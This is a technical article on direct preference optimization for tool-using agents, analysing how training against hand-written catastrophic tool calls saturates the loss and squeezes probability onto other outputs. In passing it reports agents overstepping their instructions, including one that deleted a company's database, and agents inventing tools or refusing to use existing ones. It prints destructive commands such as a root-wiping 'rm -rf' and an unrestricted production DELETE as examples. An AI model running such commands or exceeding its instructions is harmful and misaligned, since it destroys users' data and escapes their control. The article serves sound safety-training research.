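# Direct preference optimization with rejected tool calls the model would almost never make

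## The preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training. The trainer supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to human judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it. They tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue. Trainers now also apply it to agents, which are language models that act through other software. For agents, the worse response is sometimes disastrous, such as a command that deletes a company's production database. Such pairs are unusual for DPO because it works partly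 by lowering the probability of the worse response, and the model may already give that response almost no probability.

### Tool calls as text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the software running the model draws the next token from that distribution.

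An agent also acts by generating text. The developer lists the available tools in the prompt, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The application then runs the operation and returns the output, and the model writes either another call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes this process, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". For DPO, a tool call is therefore a string of tokens like any other, and it does harm only when the application executes it. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the declared format, but a correctly formatted call can still name the wrong database.

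Take an agent with two tools, one for database queries and one for shell commands. A user asks it to clear old sessions from the staging database, the copy that developers use for testing. Here are three calls it could write:

```
Chosen:     run_sql(database="staging",
              query="DELETE FROM sessions
                     WHERE last_seen < now() - interval '30 days'")

Near-miss:  run_sql(database="production",
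              query="DELETE FROM sessions")

Remote:     run_shell(command="rm -rf --no-preserve-root /")
```

The chosen call deletes sessions older than 30 days from the staging database. The near-miss call targets the production database, which serves real customers, and omits the WHERE condition, so it deletes every session there. The remote call has nothing to do with the request and wipes the machine's disk. Both disasters are realistic enough to guard against. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's safety instructions, which require confirmation before the agent drops database tables or runs `rm -rf`. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that overstep their instructions, cites a Tom's Hardware report of an agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

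The probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

```
log π(y | x) = log π(y1 | x) + log π(y2 | x, y1) + log π(y3 | x, y1, y2) + ...
```

Here x is the prompt, y the response and π the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to "production" where the chosen call has "staging", 0.05 to ending the query straight after the table name, and close to 1 to everything else in the near-miss call. That call then has a log-probability of −6.9 − 3.0 = −9.9, which is a probability of about one in 20,000. For the remote call, suppose the probabilities are 0.001 for picking the shell tool, 0.01 for starting with `rm` and 0.00001 for aiming it at the root of the file system. The log-probabilities sum to −23.0, which is a probability of one in ten billion.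 In both calls, a few tokens account for nearly all of the improbability, and the formatting adds almost none.

### Who writes the two responses

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For an agent, the prompt includes the tool definitions and whatever has happened so far, and the response can be anything from one call to a complete run. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used complete runs, collecting 3,888 of them from 27 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools. Two evaluator models scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, and Plaut kept pairs whose scores on the relevant measure differed by at least 2. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built pairs for cases where the needed tool is missing. In the chosen response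 the agent admits that it has no suitable tool, and in the rejected one it invents a tool and its output. To keep the model from becoming passive, they added pairs in which the tool exists and the agent refuses to use it in the rejected response.

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Responses sampled from the policy are on-policy data, while responses from a person or another model are off-policy. The original method of Rafailov and colleagues is nearly on-policy, since it samples both responses from the model about to be trained with DPO and then asks people which they prefer. For existing datasets whose source model is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the data and the model.

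Safety data for tool use often comes from a source other than the model being trained. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) created rejected examples by using Gemini 3.0 Pro to damage good tool traces in prescribed ways, such as omitting an essential call. This produced 3,000 examples, and a separate perturbation model then generated more, for a total of 18,654 pairs. Rejected traces made this way resemble the chosen ones because they are altered versions of them.

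The chosen and rejected responses in a pair can come from different sources. The analysis in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each its own distribution. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a choice of source only for the chosen responses. The developers compared human-written refusals with refusals the model produced under a special system prompt, and adopted the model's own. The rejected response was the model's ordinary one, at least in the scheme with human-written refusals.

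Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point out that both responses in an off-policy pair are likely to have low probability under the model. A catastrophic tool call that a safety team writes by hand is an extreme case, because the team chooses something the model should never do.

### Three meanings of "far from the policy"

Describing such a call as "far from the policy" conflates three properties that later turn out to have different effects.

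One meaning of "almost never" is that the exact string is improbable. The log-probability above measures this, but it is not very informative on its own because it falls with length. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, even though every token is likely. By this measure, almost any long response written by another model will look far from what the model being trained would write.

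A rejected tool call can also be improbable in the sense that the model would rarely perform the act in any wording. An agent can empty a production table with DELETE, with TRUNCATE, with a condition that is always true, or through a script. The probability of the act is the sum over all of these strings, so it is at least as large as the probability of any one of them and can be far larger. Computing it exactly is feasible only in very small cases. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, did so for a small model, a single prompt and outputs of two tokens, which took about 50,000 evaluations. For real tool calls, the trainer has to sample outputs and count how often the act occurs. Zero occurrences in 10,000 samples only rules out, at 95% confidence, rates above roughly 3 in 10,000.

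Trainers should probably count how often a model makes the rejected kind of call, and only sometimes assume the answer. Plaut expected models to start out safe on ToolEmu, but all 19 open-weight models scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity rather than gathering information. Before DPO, the model Yin and colleagues trained invented tools on 90.2% of the prompts that offered none. The rejected responses therefore described an act close to the model's default, however likely or unlikely the exact strings were. DPO lowered the rate to 55.8% but made ordinary tool use somewhat worse. Neither result concerns wiping a disk, for which a very low rate seems a safer guess.

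The remaining meaning is that the rejected response is unlike the chosen one. This describes the pair and does not involve the policy's probabilities. Ren and Sutherland's analysis also separates the two, with one term measuring how strongly an update on one response changes the predictions for another and a different term containing the current probabilities. Shared tokens are a crude proxy for that kind of similarity. The near-miss call first differs from the chosen call at the name of the database, while the remote call first differs at the name of the tool.

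With two more rejected responses added to the example, the properties come apart:

| Rejected response | Exact string improbable? | Act improbable in any wording? | Unlike the chosen call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remote call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production delete with another model's long preamble, for a policy that often makes this mistake | Yes | No | Partly |
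| A short question about which staging database the user means | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows are for a policy that rarely touches production. For a policy that often does, the near-miss call's entry in the middle column would change to "No", even though the call's text would be the same.

### Why anyone trains on calls the model does not make

An alternative is to use reinforcement learning, letting the agent act in a sandbox and penalizing whatever goes wrong. The trainer samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. Zhao and colleagues point out that this directly reduces the probability of a low-reward response only if that response is sampled. Otherwise, its probability can fall only indirectly, as other responses gain probability or as a penalty on similar responses carries over.

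Training on a model's own samples can miss rare acts. Suppose the agent empties the production table once in a million relevant requests. A training run with 100,000 samples on such requests has about a 10% chance of containing an instance, whereas a billion requests after release would contain about a thousand. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a more severe version of the problem in group-relative methods, which score each response against others sampled from the same prompt. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the update is zero. An agent that behaves well in all its samples therefore gets no training signal from them, however bad its rare failures are.

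Zhao and colleagues saw this in their two-token experiment, where the bad outputs were mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first, but little after that. A variant that used a second model to search for bad outputs kept reducing it, with nearly the same average reward. This is evidence that sampling was what limited the standard method, though the setting was much simpler than an agent's.

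On-policy preference data has the same limit. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses the most harmful of the model's own samples as the rejected response, if any are unsafe. One of the comparison methods in *SafeBranch* (2026) pairs an embodied agent's own safe and unsafe runs, so it needs the agent to produce unsafe runs first. Off-policy DPO avoids this problem because a model can compute the probability of any text, including text it would never have generated. The trainer can write a destructive tool call, such as a deletion, and train against it directly without waiting for the agent to make it.

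### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward R while staying close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO. A parameter β sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this aim takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(R/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

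```
R(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ of the difference in their rewards, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the difference. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model, and the separate reward model drops out. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

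```
L = −log σ(β · m)

m = [log π(y_c | x) − log π_ref(y_c | x)]
    − [log π(y_r | x) − log π_ref(y_r | x)]
```

Each square bracket is a log-ratio, which measures how much log-probability a response has gained since DPO began. The margin m is the difference between the two log-ratios, and the loss falls as m grows.

β converts the margin into confidence. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarization task. At 0.1, a margin of 10 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen about 22,000-fold over the reference model's, yet σ(β · m) is only 0.73. At 0.5 the same margin gives 0.99. A lower β therefore lets the policy drift further before the loss is content to stop, which is why Plaut tried 0.05 as the more aggressive setting. Plaut also trained some models in two stages and took the output of the first stage as the reference model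 for the second, so "before DPO" there means before the current stage.

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss:

```
∇L = −β · σ(−β · m) · [ ∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x) ]
```

The bracket contains one term that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and another that lowers that of the rejected one. A single coefficient, β · σ(−β · m), multiplies both. It is largest when the margin m is negative and approaches zero as the margin grows, at which point the pair is saturated. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training with the same two terms but without the coefficient, and on summarization the model produced the word "when" over and over.

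The push to raise the chosen response's probability and the push to lower the rejected response's share one coefficient, so both nearly stop once either has made the margin large. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can decrease even when the chosen response's log-probability falls, as long as the rejected response's falls further. This drop in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. The loss doesn't specify where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland find that much of it can go to whichever output was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

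The coefficient does not include the absolute probability of the rejected call. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and with β at 0.1 the coefficient is 0.05. It is 0.05 for both the near-miss call, with a probability of one in 20,000, and the remote call, with a probability of one in ten billion, and it would be the same for a rejected response that the policy gave half the time.

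## Why the loss is satisfied so quickly

The coefficient starts at the same value for every pair because the margin measures only what has changed since DPO began. Regrouping its terms makes this visible:

```
m = [log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)]
    − [log π_ref(y_c | x) − log π_ref(y_r | x)]
```

The top bracket is the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one under the policy, and the bottom bracket is the same quantity under the reference model. Suppose the model writes the chosen call half the time before training. Its log-probability is −0.7 and that of the rejected call is −23.0, so the log-odds favour the chosen call by 22.3. The bottom bracket is also 22.3 at this point, so subtracting it leaves zero. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a paper on preference distillation, shows that every pair starts at zero, with a coefficient of β/2.

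At β = 0.1, DPO starts this pair with a coefficient of 0.05. A loss of the same form without the reference model would start it at about 0.01, because the chosen call is already far more likely than the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland note that DPO makes smaller updates on well-separated pairs, but they measure separation relative to the reference model. DPO's coefficients are exactly equal across pairs only at the first update, because training on some pairs also changes the model's predictions for others. A later pair can therefore begin with a positive margin if it resembles earlier ones.

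### The first token that differs

The chosen and rejected calls share all their tokens up to the point where they diverge, so the first tokens that differ get their probabilities from the same distribution. The model computes this distribution by giving each token in the vocabulary a logit, which can be any real number, then exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to 1. The calculation below assumes that each logit can move freely, because this makes the effect of a DPO step easiest to see. This is a simplification, since the logits in a real network depend on shared weights.

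Let p be the vector of probabilities, and let e_c and e_r be vectors with a 1 at the chosen or the rejected token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is its own vector minus p. DPO takes the difference of two such gradients, and p cancels:

```
∇ log p_c − ∇ log p_r = (e_c − p) − (e_r − p) = e_c − e_r
```

The update raises the chosen token's logit by a small amount s, the learning rate times the coefficient, and lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount. It leaves every other logit alone. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

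```
chosen:     s · (1 − p_c + p_r)
rejected:  −s · (1 + p_c − p_r)
```

If a small update raises the chosen token's logit by s and lowers the rejected token's logit by s, the margin grows by 2s whatever the tokens' probabilities are. The probabilities determine how much of that growth comes from each token. When the chosen token has probability 0.99 and the rejected token has probability 0.000001, the chosen log-probability rises by about 0.01s and the rejected one falls by about 1.99s, so the rejected token accounts for about 99.5% of the growth.

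This imbalance comes almost entirely from the chosen token's high probability. If the rejected token had a probability of 0.001, like "production" in the near-miss call, the figures would be 0.011s and 1.989s. If the chosen token were also unlikely, at 0.01, the two sides would contribute nearly equally. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so that of a token at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, while the rejected token's log-probability can fall without limit.

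The probability of a whole response also cannot exceed 1, so a chosen call that starts at 0.5 can add at most 0.7 nats to the margin. A nat is one unit of natural log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A chosen response that another model wrote may start at a much lower probability and have more room to rise. In a safety pair where the agent would make the chosen call anyway, almost all of a large margin has to come from lowering the probability of the rejected call.

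### Tokens that only the rejected call reaches

After the calls diverge, each continues from its own prefix. At a rejected-only position there is no chosen token, so p no longer cancels. The update to the logits is −s · (e_r − p), and the rejected token's log-probability changes by −s times the squared length of that vector:

```
|e_r − p|² = (1 − p_r)² + (sum of the other tokens' squared probabilities)
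```

If the rejected token is very unlikely and the model puts nearly all its probability on one other token, both terms are close to 1 and the total is about 2. If the model spreads its probability over many alternatives, the total is nearer 1. If the rejected token has probability 0.99, the total is at most about 0.0002. An improbable token's log-probability can therefore fall roughly 10,000 times as fast.

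In a rejected call that the model would almost never make, nearly all the early growth in the margin therefore comes from the three improbable tokens (the shell tool, `rm` and the root of the file system). The quotation marks and brackets, which are nearly certain once the call has begun, barely change in probability.

Two reinforcement learning papers report measurements consistent with this explanation, though neither tested DPO. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that the size of a token's gradient over all of a model's parameters was roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that low-probability tokens made up most of the total gradient in a training step even though the model sampled them infrequently. An off-policy DPO dataset supplies such tokens on every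 pass, even if the model would never sample them.

The DPO gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. In *InfoPO*, however, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue that the gradient becomes extremely large in this case, because the formula divides by that probability. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) similarly warn of unbounded updates. The derivative with respect to the probability itself does grow without limit. But training changes the weights that produce the logits, and a small change in a logit changes a tiny probability only in proportion to that probability. The two factors cancel, so the squared length of the logit gradient is at most 2 per token, times the square of a coefficient that is also shrinking. The rejected response can still dominate the update, as both papers maintain.

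### How fast the coefficient falls

The coefficient β · σ(−β · m) depends on β and the margin alone:

| β | Margin 0 | 10 nats | 20 nats | 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.00002 | below 10⁻¹¹ |

At β = 0.1, a margin of 20 nats removes about three quarters of the starting coefficient, and 50 nats removes almost 99% of it. A 40-token rejected call can produce a 50-nat margin by losing an average of 1.25 nats per token, which divides each token's probability by about 3.5. For a remote call of that length, the total probability falls from one in ten billion to about two in 10³². An agent would not produce the call in any realistic number of attempts at either probability, but the drop is enough to remove nearly all of the pair's coefficient.

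Most of the margin's growth happens early. Under ordinary gradient descent, the margin grows at a rate proportional to the coefficient if the gradients of the two log-probabilities keep the same size and direction. Under that assumption, with β = 0.1, going from 20 to 50 nats takes about 17 times as many updates as going from 0 to 20, and later growth is only logarithmic in the number of updates.

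Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the decline on ordinary chat data in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained four models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters on each of two preference datasets and tracked the average coefficient on held-out pairs. Over the first 4,500 training examples, it fell by 3.7% to 67.6%. The two small models lost at least 43.5% on both datasets, whereas LLaMA-7B lost at most 5%. Saturation is therefore not automatic, and may be slow for a large model at a low learning rate. These pairs also differ from pairs with catastrophic tool calls, where a few very improbable tokens could build up the margin faster. No comparable measurement for tool calls seems to exist, so the speed there is inferred from the gradient.

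A larger β makes the loss saturate at a smaller margin. The margin needed to cut the coefficient to a given fraction of its starting value is proportional to 1/β, so a pair at β = 0.05 has to move twice as far as one at 0.1. Ren and Sutherland say that a larger β makes the model update less once the margin m is positive. Because β also multiplies the whole coefficient, this is true only when β · m exceeds about 1.28, which at β = 0.1 means a margin of about 13 nats. Below that, a larger β still gives a larger coefficient.

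Response length matters because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. The log-ratio of a 400-token response falls by 50 nats if each token's log-probability falls by 0.125 nats, which is only a 12% drop in its probability. But length is a poor guide to how fast the log-ratio falls, since predictable tokens contribute little. By the squared-length formula, 200 tokens at a probability of 0.9 together contribute at most as much as two very improbable ones. The loss on a long rejected response saturates fastest when much of the wording is improbable under the policy, as is often the case with text from another model.

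### What saturation costs the chosen response

Mouiche and Bahi point out that because the two responses share the coefficient, training on the chosen call also ends when the rejected call's probability collapses. Their method slows this process by weakening the rejected term.

How much the model has learned from the chosen response by then depends on what the rejected response contains. For example, the chosen call includes a WHERE condition that restricts the deletion to old sessions. If the model writes WHERE after `DELETE FROM sessions` with a probability of 0.70 and otherwise ends the query, it can still learn from the chosen response, because ending the query there would delete every session.

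With free logits, we can calculate the improvement for any rejected call. If the rejected call has three very improbable tokens, the log-probability of each has fallen by about 17 nats by the time the margin reaches 50, and the probability of WHERE has risen to 0.94. If it has 40 such tokens, each needs to fall by only 1.25 nats, so the margin reaches 50 after far less training, when the probability of WHERE is only 0.76. In both cases the coefficient is now about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, so further passes over the pair add little. The agent trained on the pair with 40 improbable tokens still omits the condition almost a quarter of the time, even though its loss is as low as the other agent's.

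A real network would not keep these positions separate, and the model might learn the WHERE condition from other pairs in the dataset too. The fading coefficient also has a purpose, since Rafailov and colleagues got degenerate text when they removed it. It becomes a problem when one term accounts for nearly all of a large margin while the model could still learn from the other.

### Why no margin is large enough

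The loss never reaches a minimum on a pair whose preference always goes the same way. If a share q of raters preferred the chosen response, the average loss would be lowest at the margin m where σ(β · m) = q. At β = 0.1, that margin is 14 nats for a share of 80% and 46 nats for 99%. A larger margin would raise the loss from the raters who disagreed by more than it lowered the loss from the rest. At 100%, no rater disagrees, so no finite margin satisfies the equation.

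*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the pull toward the reference model can fail. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response is always preferred to another, the difference in their rewards must be infinite. No finite β can offset an infinite difference, so the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability relative to the chosen one.

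Limited data creates the same problem for preferences that are not certain. If 80% of people prefer a response but the dataset contains only one judgment, in its favor, the observed share is 100%. Preference datasets usually have a single label per pair, so this is the normal case. For a catastrophic tool call, the true share is probably close to 100% anyway, and the trainer deliberately labels the call as rejected in every comparison.

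Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a toy problem with three actions, no prompt and one observed comparison for each pair of actions. Action A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds, and DPO converged to always choosing A at every regularization strength they tried. They used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so it can keep taking sizeable steps even when a fading coefficient shrinks all the gradients together. In a mixed dataset, the unsaturated pairs determine that estimate, so the saturated ones have little influence.

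Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why the older two-stage method may be more robust. A separately trained reward model would need infinite rewards to fit a preference that always goes the same way, but regularization keeps its rewards finite. The reinforcement learning stage then balances a finite reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Early stopping can still limit the drift, and IPO, the loss they propose instead, has a finite target margin.

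The trainer wants the catastrophic call to have a probability of zero. This would also add almost no penalty under the original reinforcement learning objective, which penalizes the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model over the policy's own outputs. Removing a response with a probability of one in ten billion, and sharing that probability among the others in proportion, adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to that average. The weak pull toward the reference model matters because the same updates can change the probabilities of other responses, and a pair's DPO loss contains no term for responses outside the pair.

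### Loss and accuracy curves

Training metrics look excellent on such pairs. The loss on a pair starts at 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.127 at a margin of 20 nats and 0.007 at 50. Trainers often also track reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. A margin of 0.001 counts the same as a margin of 50, so a pair can count as correct after one successful update. Comparing the raw probabilities of the two calls would be no more informative, because the chosen call was already billions of times more likely before training.

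The loss can be low even if the chosen response becomes less likely. Cho and colleagues mapped the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss was lowest where the rejected probability approached zero, whatever the chosen probability was. At β = 0.1, a policy that raises the chosen response to 0.9 and cuts the rejected one to 0.01 has a loss of 0.55. A policy that cuts the chosen response to 0.04 and the rejected one to one in ten billion has a loss of 0.15, even though it gives about 96% of its probability to responses outside the pair.

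Mouiche and Bahi recorded a milder version of this in practice. When they trained Pythia-410M, the smallest of their models, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the margin grew by 14.45 nats because the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats on average, while that of the chosen ones fell by 11.90.

Averages over a mixed dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain catastrophic calls and their loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.007, while the loss on the ordinary pairs has fallen only to 0.65. The average loss is then 0.52, which looks like good progress, but the catastrophic pairs account for four fifths of the drop. Plotting the two groups separately would reveal this, as would plotting the chosen and rejected log-probabilities instead of their difference.

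## Where the probability goes when an unlikely output is pushed down

The probabilities at a token position sum to one, so when DPO lowers one token's probability, the other tokens together gain the same amount. If the rejected token has a probability of 0.0001, the others can gain at most 0.0001 in total. But the same update also moves probability among the other tokens, and the amount moved can be about a thousand times the rejected token's original probability.

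### One position with four possible tokens

Suppose an agent has written `rm -rf` and is choosing what to delete. It gives `build/` a probability of 0.70, `tmp/` 0.20, `cache/` 0.0999 and `/`, the root of the file system, 0.0001. The rejected call continues with `/`. The chosen call uses the database tool and never gets here, so this is a rejected-only position. (At the first token that differs, the push on the chosen token cancels the effect described below.)

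Written out token by token, the logit update for such positions, −s · (e_r − p) with step size s, is

```
rejected token:      −s · (1 − p_r)
every other token:   +s · p_i
```

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. With a step size of 1, `build/` gains 0.70 and `tmp/` gains 0.20, so the odds of `build/` against `tmp/` grow by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The third column below shows the probabilities after rescaling. The last column shows what happens if the trainer rejects `build/` instead.

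| Target | Before | After pushing down `/` | After pushing down `build/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `build/` | 0.70 | 0.799 | 0.594 |
| `tmp/` | 0.20 | 0.138 | 0.280 |
| `cache/` | 0.0999 | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| `/` | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Pushing down `/` frees only 0.00008 of probability, but `build/` gains 0.099. Nearly all of that gain comes from `tmp/` and `cache/`, which each lose about a third of their probability even though the preference pair contained no information about either. Pushing down `build/` instead frees 0.106, and all three alternatives gain, as one would expect.

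A small-step approximation shows where the line falls. The log-probability of a token other than the rejected one changes by

```
s · (p_i − C),    where C = (sum of all squared probabilities) − p_r
```

Tokens whose probability is above the cut-off C gain probability, and those below it lose probability. The squared probabilities in the example sum to 0.54. When the rejected token is `/`, C is also about 0.54, and only `build/` exceeds it. When the rejected token is `build/`, C is 0.54 − 0.70 = −0.16, and every token exceeds it.

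The cut-off depends on the rejected token's probability only through a subtraction, so once the token is unlikely enough, making it even less likely makes no difference. Lowering the probability of `/` from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the figure assumed earlier for the remote call, leaves the other three results unchanged to three decimals. For a given step, pushing down "production" at 0.001 has about the same squeezing effect on the other tokens as pushing down a token at one in a billion.

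The shape of the rest of the distribution matters more. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.009, the same step removes about 62% of the second token's probability but adds only 0.006 to the top one. When the agent is already nearly certain, squeezing makes the alternatives much less likely but barely changes what the agent usually does.

A step size of 1 is far larger than a single DPO update, but small updates add up. In the earlier calculation with three very improbable tokens, each token lost about 17 nats by the time the margin reached 50. If small steps pushed `/` down by 17 nats here, they would also reduce the probability of `tmp/` from 0.20 to roughly one in ten thousand.

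### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland study multi-class logistic regression, a model with a single softmax whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that a negative update on one output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. Both results follow because the update multiplies each probability by exp(change in logit), then divides by the probability-weighted average of those factors. The rejected output must lose probability because its factor is the only one below one, and the most likely other output must gain because its factor is the largest. This holds for updates of any size.

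They also prove that if all outputs start out equally likely, the others share the freed probability equally. Their remaining statements are trends, which they support with approximations and simulations:

- Outputs with high probability tend to gain, and outputs with low probability tend to lose.
- A more peaked distribution squeezes more, until every output except the top one falls.
- A less likely rejected output makes the losses elsewhere worse.

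The cut-off formula is consistent with these trends and also shows why they do not always hold. If two tokens have a probability of 0.45 each, the squared probabilities sum to about 0.42, so both tokens are above the cut-off and gain probability. The effect is therefore a transfer to the single most likely output only when the distribution is peaked.

The simulation used 50 classes, 5 random features and a step size of 0.5. On a nearly flat distribution, pushing down one class spread its probability evenly across the others. In a second distribution, classes 5 to 11 were likely. Pushing down class 11, the most likely one, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which started with a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes.

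Mouiche and Bahi repeated the simulation with both numbers of classes and report the same failure. In their low-probability case, though, the update had almost stopped changing the distribution, moving it by about 0.000003. That would make sense if the top class already had nearly all the probability.

All of this concerns only the negative update. A DPO step also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, and Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two updates to future work. They expect squeezing to dominate when the chosen and rejected contexts are dissimilar.

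### From the rejected call to the calls the agent makes

On the numbers used earlier, the agent would reach `rm` about once in 100,000 attempts at the database task, so the directory it prefers at that point hardly matters in itself. Squeezing matters because the same weights produce the distribution at every other position, so it can change the agent's output there too.

Ren and Sutherland describe this route with a formula for how one training step at position u changes the predictions at another position o. A "position" here includes the prompt and all the tokens written so far. For a small learning rate η,

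```
change in log-probabilities at o  ≈  −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)
```

G(u) is the residual, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u, the position being trained. On the rejected side of a DPO pair it equals β · σ(−β · m) times (e_r − p), which sets the direction and strength of the push. K(o, u) measures the similarity between the two positions by multiplying the gradients of their logits with respect to all the model's parameters. It determines how much of the push at u carries over to o. A(o) converts changes in logits at o into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities at o, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

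Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis. Ren calls the three parts prediction gap, similarity and normalization, and compares them to a force that originates in G and is then shaped by K and A. For a DPO pair, the total change at o is the sum of these contributions from every position in both responses. The chosen response pushes its own tokens up.

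The formula is easiest to follow if training changes only the last layer. K then reduces to a single number, which is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. Suppose the agent often has to choose a directory to list, and 30% of the push from the `rm -rf` position carries over to that choice. The logits for `build/`, `tmp/` and `cache/` rise by 0.21, 0.06 and 0.03, which is 30% of their probabilities at the `rm -rf` position. If their probabilities at the listing position were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, they become 0.335, 0.385 and 0.280. `build/` gains even though `tmp/` was the most likely choice. The push carries over the ranking from the rejected position, so it reinforces the agent's usual choice elsewhere only if similar options are most likely at both positions.

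K need not reflect similarity in meaning. Using handwritten digits, Ren and Sutherland show that training a network on a 4 also makes it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the images look alike. In their language models, the responses written by ChatGPT were all very similar to one another by this measure, regardless of topic. Tool calls share a rigid format, which may make their contexts similar too, but neither group measured that.

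The analysis also assumes that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this directly on the digits. The full calculation took too much compute for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on the size of K, and that bound looked stable.

### Measurements on chat models

To see whether language models behave this way, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 pairs at random from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and another 5,000 from UltraFeedback, a second chat preference dataset.

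They then picked 500 of the training prompts and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to each. These included the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases, responses with the same format but a different meaning, good answers to unrelated prompts, a random English sentence, and the chosen response with its words shuffled. Tracking these responses is useful because DPO never trains directly on most of them.

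The order of decline is consistent with the similarity term. The rejected response lost probability faster than its own paraphrases, followed by paraphrases of the chosen response and then the chosen response itself. In several models, the chosen response's probability rose at first and then declined. By the end, all the tracked responses had lost probability, including text unrelated to either side of the pair.

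Probability moved to the greedy continuation, the most likely token at each position, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within 8 epochs (passes over the training data). For comparison, ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −130 to −90.

At each position, the model is given the chosen response up to that point, and the measure records the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum shows how peaked the distributions along the chosen response have become. It is not the log-probability of a text that the model would write, because each prediction is conditioned on the chosen response's tokens, not on the most likely ones. Where the chosen token is also the most likely one, the two curves move together. The chosen response presumably lost most of its probability at positions where its wording differed from what the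 model would have written.

Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before DPO, using none, one epoch or ten. More fine-tuning led to faster declines once DPO began. The theory predicts this, because longer fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes the distributions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. The declines were slower when they also trained on the rejected responses before DPO, which makes those responses more likely.

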